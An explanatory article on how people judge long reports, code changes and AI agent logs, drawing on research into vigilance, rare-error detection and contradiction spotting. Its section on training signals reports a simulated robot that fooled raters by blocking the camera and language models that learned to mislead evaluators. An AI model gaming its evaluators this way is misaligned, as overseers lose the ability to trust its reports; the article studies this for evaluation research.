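# Human evaluation of long documents and multi-step work

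## What it means to judge a long piece of work

Human evaluation of long work means asking people to judge texts, code and records of actions that are too long to read with equal care throughout. The work may be a summary of a novel, a research report, a code change that affects a hundred files, or the log of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line). Developers use these judgments to train and rank AI systems, and others use them to decide whether they can rely on the work.

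Suppose a rater has an hour to judge a 40-page AI-written report that cites 150 sources. At 400 words a page, the report is 16,000 words long, and reading it once at 250 words a minute takes 64 minutes. Checking each source for two minutes would take another five hours. If the rater skipped the reading and used the whole hour for the sources, each would get 24 seconds. The rater will have to leave some of the work unexamined, and the final score won't show which part.

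Forty pages is at the long end of what current systems write. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find, and the systems' average report lengths ranged from about 4,100 to 9,000 words. Shorter reports can still contain many citations. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports that 74 to 78 in-text citations are typical in reports of only 1,500 to 4,000 words. An hour is more time than experts spent on each report in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, for which Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired experts to read and rank sets of three reports. Each set took them 45 to 50 minutes, or about a quarter of an hour per report.

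### Four kinds of length

"Length" can mean at least four things here, and they make trouble in different ways.

The most obvious kind of length is that of the work product, the thing being judged. A model might write out 5,000 sums with their answers in one go. The list would fill a hundred pages, but judging it would take little more than stamina, because there is no source to consult and no sum depends on any other.

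The length of the source is the amount of material that the work product must be consistent with. For example, a legal assistant might report that a 900-page transcript never mentions a certain bank account. The claim is one sentence, and the assistant may have reached it with a single search, but an evaluator who wants to be certain has to read all 900 pages.

Work can also be long in the number of steps that produced it. An AI agent might take 300 steps to book a train ticket, even if the request and the confirmation are one line each. A judge who only has to check that the ticket is right can ignore the steps, but checking whether the agent also opened the user's private mail along the way means going through the task record (the log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results).

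Finally, two passages that someone must compare can be far apart. For example, a ten-page contract might set a payment deadline of 30 days on page 1 and 45 days on page 10. Each clause is fine alone, but they contradict each other. This kind of length, the distance between passages, is limited by the length of the text, but it can matter even in a ten-page document, which most people would call short.

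The rater's 40-page report is long in all four ways. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users receive the report with a table of contents, a list of the sources used, and a history of the research activity. A figure on page 3 may also contradict the conclusion on page 38.

### Units, defects and omissions

A unit is a part small enough to judge on its own, such as a clause, a claim, a document or a step. The number of units in a text depends on who divides it. In *MiroEval* (2026), a test of deep research systems, right, wrong and unverifiable claims together average about 57 per report for OpenAI's system and 65 for MiroThinker-H1. Dividing the same reports more finely would give more claims.

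Say the 40-page report contains 300 claims. A defect is an error that a perfect judge would mark. If 15 of the claims are wrong, the defect rate is 5%. If the rater marks 6 of those 15, the detection rate is 40%. (The rater may also mark some claims that are in fact right. Those false alarms matter, but they don't enter the detection rate.)

An omission is something that the work product should contain but doesn't. It is awkward to judge because it belongs to no unit. A judge can check all 300 claims in a report on a drug, find every one correct, and never notice that the report leaves out the drug's main side effect. Huang and colleagues make the same point about automatic fact checks, which can catch an unsupported statement but can't penalise missing knowledge.

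A rater who gives the report 7 out of 10 has made a whole-text judgment, while one who marks each of the 300 claims as right or wrong has made unit-level judgments, which somebody then has to combine into a score. The two scores can differ because some qualities belong to no single claim. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, list overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics.

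### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is how often a judgment matches the truth, or the best available stand-in for it. Agreement is how often raters give the same judgment. People often report agreement because they have no truth to compare with, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy when raters miss the same things. For example, two raters who skip the same page will both report no errors on it, whether or not it has any.

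Even as a measure of consistency, raw agreement flatters, because raters who guessed would sometimes match. Kappa is the usual correction. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work it through on a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, label 20 fetal heart recordings:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
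| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. Now imagine that both ignored the recordings and handed out labels at random, each at their usual rate. A labels 30% abnormal and C 45%, so both would choose "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time. Chance alone yields 52% agreement. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

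kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of long reports, with three experts per pair, to produce training data. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement is about 50%, so the kappa is only 0.43.

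Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is rare, and "this is an error" is usually a rare answer in long work. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were sound enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%). Nearly all the dogs passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

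The low figure reflects real disagreement about which claims are wrong. If two raters each mark 6 of the 300 claims in the long report as errors, with no mark in common, they agree on 288 claims, or 96%, but kappa is slightly below zero. The 96% is correct but nearly useless, because the raters never agreed on an error. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on the rare category separately, and here that would be zero.

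### What a judge may be asked

A judge may have to say which of two works is better. In *CompareDR* (2026) a reviewer sees two anonymised reports and chooses A, B or a tie, once for overall quality and once for each of five dimensions. Hwang and colleagues had their experts award gold, silver and bronze to three reports. They give the usual reasons for preferring comparisons to scores: there is no single correct report to score against, raters don't have to learn precise definitions of each criterion, and a comparison can show small differences that a fixed scale would hide. But the result is only relative, so the winning report may still be bad.

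To judge how good a piece of work is, a rater needs to apply the same standard to each piece. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had annotators rate reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality.

A rater asked whether a work contains any serious error can stop and answer yes after finding one, and can point to it as evidence. Answering no honestly takes more effort because the rater has to check the whole work, yet no is also the answer a tired rater gives by default.

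How well a judge can spot omissions depends on what they already know. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how far a report covered all the aspects they expected. Someone new to the subject would expect less and so would probably notice fewer omissions. For the other questions, the experts flagged irrelevant passages as they read the full report, then picked 5 to 8 central claims and checked those against the cited evidence.

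A report can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Raters can prefer it to its rival and give it 8 out of 10 even though its main recommendation rests on a trial that never took place and it leaves out the best evidence on the other side. The result "raters preferred system A" therefore shows only how A compared with its rival, and doesn't establish that its reports were accurate or complete.

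### How judgments become a training signal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. Developers later applied the method to language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. First, developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

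The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to relate raters' choices to numerical rewards. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). That chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the first is one point higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). These methods still learn from raters' choices, so the problem described next applies to them too.

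Suppose two reports are equally good except that one contains an invented statistic. Raters who notice it choose the other report, and the rest choose at random. If 20% notice, the clean report wins 60% of the time (the 20%, plus half of the remaining 80%), and the reward model learns to score invented statistics slightly lower. If nobody notices, each report wins half the time and the reward model learns nothing about invented statistics. But an invented statistic can also make a report look better researched. If 70% of the raters who miss it prefer the flawed report for that reason, that report wins 56% of the comparisons (70% of 80%), and training pushes the system towards inventing statistics even though 20% of raters noticed the invented one.

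OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. It appeared to the raters to be grasping the object, so they approved. OpenAI dealt with that case by adding visual cues to the scene. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models. Training on an imperfect reward taught them to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, while training on actual correctness had fewer such side effects.

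*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good. Two of the conditions it describes are common when people evaluate long work: raters may see only part of what matters, and those paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry.

Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. When a task has a checkable answer, they can use an automatic verifier to reward a system, and model judges now do some of the work that raters did. But a long report mostly has no checkable answer, and model judges have their own blind spots. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a system trained against such a judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate.

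### Four ways of coping

People who have to judge more than they can comfortably read use one of four methods, or a mix of them. They can read everything and trust that they are as attentive on page 38 as they were on page 2. They can split the work into units, judge each one and combine the results, but they may then miss a contradiction between pages 1 and 10. They can save more time with a spot check, in which they closely examine some units, chosen at random or by risk, and draw a conclusion about the rest. Or they can use software to select the parts a person should review, but then nobody sees the parts it leaves out.

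## Sustained attention and missed errors

Reading everything works only if the reader stays alert to the last page. Psychologists have studied sustained alertness since the Second World War, but mostly in people watching a display for rare events rather than in people reading. Watchers miss a larger share of events as time passes and when events are rarer. The effect of rarity probably carries over to reading, but it is less certain that the effect of time does.

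### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looked for the blips of German submarines. They missed more blips as a watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one equal step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. People had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in every 20 minutes, or once per hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

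Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Another group learned in advance that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals. This made no difference, so knowing that the task matters doesn't seem to be enough to keep people alert.

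### Two reasons for a miss

A rater may miss an error because they can't tell it from a sound claim, or because they have a doubt and let it pass. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells errors from non-errors. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they say "error". Estimating either one takes the false alarms as well as the detection rate:

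d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a rater's detection rate drops from 80% to 60% over an afternoon. Whether their sensitivity has dropped too depends on what happens to the false alarms:

| | Wrong claims marked | Right claims marked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
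| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

The rater who has become stricter about what to mark as an error can still tell right from wrong as well as before. An instruction to mark anything doubtful could return that rater's detection rate to 80%, with the same share of correct claims wrongly marked as originally. The rater whose sensitivity has dropped would have to wrongly mark about 24% of correct claims to get back to 80%.

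Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether the decrement comes from people becoming less sensitive to signals or stricter about reporting them, a dispute recounted in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. By 1977 the usual finding was that people became stricter, and sensitivity often didn't change. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the ordinary variation in scores. The average was 0.73, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

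When people had to compare each sight or sound with a standard held in memory, the predicted loss rose with the event rate, from near zero at the slowest rates, around five events a minute, to about 1.0 at sixty.

Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this loss might be an artefact. In many modern experiments, people raise almost no false alarms to begin with. If they become stricter about responding, their false alarm rate can barely fall, so only the detection rate drops and calculated sensitivity falls with it. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words naming four-legged creatures, and included creatures without four legs as lures for one group. Comparing only the responses to targets and lures showed that this group had become stricter but no less sensitive.

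Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani, using a different method, found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond. But when other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset, they found lapses where the earlier analysis had shown lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* argues that some, but not all, measured losses are artefacts. Document raters who rarely mark a sound claim as wrong would pose the same difficulty, because their totals wouldn't show whether they had become more cautious, less able to spot errors or inattentive.

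### Tired or bored?

There are two main accounts of why attention fades. On the resource-depletion account, which *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls the predominant one, attention is limited, and hard mental work uses it up faster than people can restore it. On the mind-wandering account, the work demands too little, so people start to respond automatically and think about something else.

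The two accounts make different predictions about harder tasks. If the stock runs down, a harder task should make the decline steeper, but if people are bored, a harder task might reduce the decline by holding their attention. There is evidence for both. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when the task drew on memory for locations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

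Robison, Flores and Rudd wrote in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (August 2026) that there was still no consensus on what causes the decrement. There may be no single cause. Following a dense argument for an hour is tiring in a way that checking 150 citations is not, and checking the citations is probably more boring.

### When errors are rare

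Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, somewhat like airport staff searching X-rays of bags. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

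People can miss rare items much more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Part of the effect may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 people, who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They had often seen the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Answers took under three seconds on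 average, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity was to blame for radiologists' errors.

Six years later, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) gave evidence that radiologists are affected after all. The study slipped 100 breast scans, 50 of them with cancers, into the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months, so that cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the specialists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers in the session.

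The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, although that difference could be chance. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. These are rough estimates from 50 cancers, but a stricter criterion in the clinic doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in misses. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the readers knew the later session was a study. But one would expect them to try harder for real patients, and they missed more of the cancers in the clinic.

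People may miss rare targets more often because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. The target was present in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. In statistical models that included mind wandering, the frequency of targets often didn't improve predictions of who would miss them. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but couldn't assign mind wandering, so it is harder to be sure that mind wandering caused the misses.

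When an error category is vague, rarity can also lead raters to widen it. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this tendency with missing rare targets. A rater looking for "overstated claims" in a careful report might start marking mild overstatements, which is less likely to happen with a clearly defined error such as a wrong date.

A more reliable author therefore makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Take a report of 300 claims, and suppose for illustration that raters miss wrong claims at the rates in Wolfe's images. If 10% of the claims are wrong, the rater catches about 25 of the 30 and leaves 5. If 1% are wrong, the rater catches 2 of the 3 and leaves 1. The better author still produces the better final report, but a tenfold improvement in the draft has become roughly a fivefold improvement after checking. (The same thing can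 happen when people approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, since a long run of harmless requests makes approval a habit.)

The errors that remain are probably also harder to recognise, because an improving author is likely to lose the obvious ones first.

### Proofreading and spreadsheets

How much a proofreader has to understand depends on the kind of error. A misspelling such as "recieve" is visible in the word itself. "Form" for "from" is a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, so a simple spell-checker misses it and the reader has to notice that the sentence doesn't work. An error of meaning can leave both the spelling and the grammar intact. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* gives the example of stretching "these many elements to cover these few needs", where only the sense shows that the writer must have meant few elements and many needs.

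In that experiment, older adults found misspellings as well as young adults did, but they did worse with errors of grammar and meaning, especially in difficult passages. So someone who is good at finding misspellings may still miss the errors that matter in an AI-written report, which will contain few misspellings. A wrong figure in such a report may not look odd, and the reader can catch it only by knowing the subject or opening the source.

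Familiarity with a text can make its errors harder to notice. Someone checking their own report knows what each sentence is supposed to say, and may read the intended word in place of the one on the page. A rater who has seen three drafts of a report may have the same problem, although they will also understand the report better than a newcomer.

Spreadsheets are useful for studying inspection because researchers can plant a known number of errors in them. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. Across eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants in total, the detection rate was also 63%.

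Neither great length nor a lack of warning explains those misses. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues planted eight errors in a spreadsheet only one page long. They noted that reviewers in earlier studies had found few of the errors present, even when explicitly looking for them. A reader can be fresh, warned and unhurried and still miss a third of the errors. Fatigue and the rarity of errors would add to the misses.

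### From watching a display to reading a report

Shalev introduces the clock test by remarking that a spelling mistake is easier to spot in one sentence than in a long text. The comparison is imperfect because Mackworth's subjects watched a clock hand and had about a second to notice a skip, whereas a reader can spend as long as they like on a page that contains an error.

Text stays in view, which may matter a lot. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence and concluded that detection doesn't decline over time when the signals stay in view. Readers also set their own pace, so they can slow down for a hard passage. The fast tasks that produced some of the largest losses of sensitivity in See's analysis have no close equivalent in reading. The subject of a report may also interest the reader.

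Practice also counters the decline. A participant at a 1961 symposium on vigilance reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. Annotators who work through a long source also get faster as they learn it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. But checking whether a source supports a claim is unlikely to become automatic, because each claim is different.

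Readers may be more likely to miss errors than this suggests. Although an error stays on the page, few people return to a page they have passed, and readers who set their own pace can skim. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* also cites evidence that the decrement appears even when people can confirm and correct their answers.

There is little direct evidence on how raters' error detection changes over a long document. A good test would plant the same errors at random positions in a long report, have people read it for several hours, and compare their detection rates early and late. Some readers would need to start in the middle, to separate the effect of tiredness from that of knowing the first half. Without such results, we can't tell how much worse a rater is on page 38 than on page 2, and it would be a mistake to use Mackworth's 10% as an estimate.

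The low-prevalence effect has better support. It appeared in the breast-scan study, where specialists worked in their own field, at their own pace, on images that stayed in view. Reading prose is a different task from reading a scan, but it shares these conditions.

### Breaks, planted errors and second readers

Breaks are the easiest remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Feedback on performance helps too. Both results come from watching tasks, but a short break takes little of a rater's time.

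Several other remedies have failed to reduce people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and splitting the image in two. Filming people made them more accurate overall, but it didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

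Planting targets works better. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of the images. Some students got 50 extra images scattered through the task, all containing a target, and learned afterwards where it was. Others got a single burst of extra images, half with targets. Both methods raised detection of real targets without adding false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and two kinds of target, planting raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Airports already use a version of this method. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one.

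The gain may not extend to other errors. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os but planted only Ts, people got no better at finding Os. Planting wrong dates in a report might therefore not make a rater more likely to notice an invented trial. It may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms rose when Wolfe and colleagues tried bursts of frequent targets in an earlier study.

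Making errors seem noticeably more common would require planting many of them. In a 300-claim report with 3 real errors, someone would have to falsify 27 more claims to reach a 10% defect rate, then make sure all 27 were corrected before anyone used the report. Planting a few is more practical, and it lets evaluators estimate how many real errors the rater missed. If a rater finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones, the 60% detection rate suggests that the report had about 15 real errors and that 6 remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too low.

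The evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. In Panko's experiment, students worked alone and then met in groups of three. They caught 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. If each student had missed errors independently, two of them would together have caught 86% (1 − 0.37²) and three would have caught 95% (1 − 0.37³), so the groups of three did slightly worse than two independent readers should.

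One likely reason is that people tend to miss the same things. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same images twice. When the images mixed two types of target, people missed a target both times in 17.8% of cases, more than chance would produce, and some targets were especially likely to be missed twice. A second reader with the same training as the first may miss the same invented trial for the same reason, so someone who knows the trials in that field would add more.

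## Memory, comprehension and skimming

Anyone who looks in the right place may see a tumour on a scan or a misspelling in a report, but noticing a contradiction requires comparing two places. If a report says on page 3 that the main trial lasted a year and on page 60 that it lasted twelve weeks, readers who reach page 60 can no longer see page 3 and have to remember what it said.

Readers can't realistically compare every claim in a long report with every other claim. A report with 300 claims contains 44,850 pairs (300 × 299 / 2), and comparing them at five seconds a pair would take about 62 hours. In practice, readers compare only the few pairs they happen to remember at the same time.

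### What readers remember

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, and six digits nearly fill it. Long-term memory holds far more. It keeps little of a text's wording, but it does keep a situation model, the reader's mental picture of the people, things and events that the text describes. Richter and Singer (2017) give the example of a text that ranks a bear above a hawk and the hawk above a wolf. Readers remember the order of the animals better than the sentences that gave it.

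A situation model can lose the details that make two statements incompatible. In the contract with two payment deadlines, a reader may remember the 30 days on page 1 only as "about a month", and the 45 days on page 10 may then seem consistent with it.

*Minding the load or loading the mind* (de Bruïne, Jolles and van den Broek, 2021) distinguishes two steps a reader must complete to notice a contradiction. First, something in the current sentence must bring the earlier statement back to mind, which usually happens without effort. The reader must then compare the two, which takes working memory.

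### Slowing down without noticing

In 1993 the psychologists Albrecht and O'Brien had people read short stories in which a later sentence contradicted an earlier one. *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes one about Mary, a strict vegetarian, who orders a cheeseburger and fries a few sentences later. In such experiments, people usually take longer to read the sentence about her order if they have read that she is a vegetarian. The sentence isn't odd on its own, so the delay suggests that they remember the earlier fact.

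De Bruïne and colleagues used the same method to measure how the distance between contradictory statements affects reading time. In one of their six-sentence stories, Mia lives on the sixth floor and has no garden, but later eats cookies in the garden. The contradiction slowed readers by about 0.8 seconds when the two statements were next to each other, and by less than 0.4 seconds when three sentences separated them.

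Other participants had to remember six consonants while they read. For them, the distance between contradictory sentences made no reliable difference, and a contradiction with the sentence just before slowed them less than it slowed people who were only reading. A rater trying to keep scoring criteria in mind may have a similar problem.

Three sentences are about 30 words, while pages 3 and 60 are more than 20,000 words apart. The experiment shows that distance matters, but not how much of the effect would remain after 57 pages.

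Readers can also slow down at a contradiction without noticing it. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, asked 180 people to judge whether each sentence of 20 short stories was consistent with everything before it. The stories were about 190 words long, and roughly 70 words of unrelated background separated the two conflicting statements. People missed 43% of the contradictions and wrongly objected to only about 4% of the matching sentences in consistent stories. Adding a picture of the earlier fact made no difference.

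These readers were looking for contradictions in texts that take less than a minute to read. They saw one sentence at a time, so they couldn't look back, which makes the task harder than reading a page. But people reading a page may not look back far either. In the eye-tracking experiment from *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?*, readers who ran into difficulty mostly reread part of the same line and seldom went back more than a line or two.

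Forgetting explains only some of the misses. After people had read all 20 stories, Frick and Schüler asked them what the earlier fact had been. For the contradictory stories, between 66% and 74% of the answers gave the version that people had read first. In an earlier study by Singer and colleagues, *Text validation* (2023), people overlooked almost half of the contradictions when they judged whether sentences were consistent. But when the researchers turned those sentences into direct questions, people did about as well on the contradictory stories as on the consistent ones, so they knew the fact but didn't use it when judging consistency.

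This suggests that asking specific questions could be an easy way to help raters, although none of these studies tested it on long documents. To answer "Is this report consistent?", a rater has to remember the two claims that conflict. If the question is instead "How long did the main trial last?", the rater knows what to look for and can find both conflicting answers by searching the text for "trial".

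### The illusion of knowing

People who miss a contradiction often believe they have understood the text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, warned 94 students that the texts they were about to read might contain contradictions and asked them to write down any they found. The students then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Half read single paragraphs, and half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. In both cases the contradiction was between the last two sentences.

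The researchers also varied the wording. One text described how erratic political opinions had become. In one version, the last sentence introduced an explanation for "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it. In the other, stability appeared as a new conclusion at the end of the sentence. The last column of the table counts students who missed the contradiction and rated their understanding 3 or 4.

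| Length of text | Contradictory information worded as | Found it | Missed it, but felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already mentioned | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | new | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | already mentioned | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | new | 38% | 51% |

Across both wordings, detection fell from 79% with one paragraph to 51% with three. The conflicting sentences were always adjacent, so the distance between them can't explain the drop. Students with longer texts were also no more reluctant to report problems. When a text had no contradiction, they wrongly reported one in the last two sentences 19% of the time, compared with 15% for students with shorter texts. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives readers more earlier ideas to connect a new sentence to, so they may connect it to one that it doesn't contradict.

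The effect of length may depend on why people are reading. The students expected true-or-false questions. Glenberg and colleagues thought that people preparing for an essay might build a better overall picture, in which case the introduction could help them.

Two earlier trials used a 1,600-word text in which a late passage conflicted with what the earlier text implied. The researchers didn't warn readers about contradictions. Over 90% of readers said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the late passage, and in interviews after the second trial nobody reported noticing the conflict. Many of them hadn't felt sure of the earlier passages either, so some probably never grasped what the late one contradicted.

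Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. If they don't notice a contradiction, they stay confident. So a rater who says "I read it closely and it all made sense" is reporting that they noticed no problems, which is weak evidence that the text is consistent.

Some readers resolve contradictions in a text without realising it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later asked them to recall the paragraphs. Those who had missed the contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others remembered both but explained the conflict away. A reader of the contract might decide, for example, that the 45 days must apply to foreign customers. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these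 results in a computer model of comprehension by exaggerating the extra weight that readers normally give to important statements. They suggest that such readers believe too strongly in the overall picture they have already formed. If that also happens with long texts, a persuasive opening could make a reader less likely to notice a later passage that undermines it.

Knowing a subject doesn't necessarily make people better judges of their own understanding. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students of physics and music theory read 16 texts from both fields, say how confident they were, and take a test. The more expertise students had in a field, the less well their confidence predicted which of its texts they would do well on. A likely reason, given by Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, is that people judge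 how familiar the subject is rather than what they learned from the text itself. An expert's feeling of having understood a report may therefore come mostly from knowing its subject. However, the participants were students, not professionals, and an expert will still recognise errors that a newcomer can't.

### How long reading takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of reading speed. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 260 words a minute, a 120,000-word novel takes 7.7 hours. Most adults read fiction at between 200 and 320 words a minute, so the same novel would take most of them between just over six hours and ten hours.

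Suppose a rater spends nearly eight hours reading a book once, without taking notes, and then has to check a summary that makes 40 claims about the plot. If finding the passage behind each claim takes three minutes, the checking adds two hours, for a total of nearly ten. A second summary of the same book would take only two more hours, as long as the rater still remembers where things are.

People notice fewer errors when they read faster. In the experiments in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986), people witnessed an event and then read an account of it that contained false details. Those who read more slowly, either naturally or because the researchers told them to, were more likely to notice a discrepancy. The task resembles checking a summary of a book against one's memory of the book.

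*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research on fast reading and concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their speed and still understand a text as well. One experiment it discusses compared normal readers, at about 250 words a minute, with skimmers at about 600 and trained speed readers at about 700. Both fast groups understood less than the normal readers. The speed readers did somewhat better than the skimmers on the gist of easy texts, but not on details. Rayner and colleagues don't object to skimming when moderate comprehension is enough.

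### Skimming is not sampling

Skimming means reading only parts of a text, chosen along the way, to get the main points in less time. In *Text skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave people only enough time to read half of each document. Those who skimmed the whole document remembered its important ideas better than those who read half of it normally. They did no better on minor details or on conclusions that required combining several statements, which noticing a contradiction also requires.

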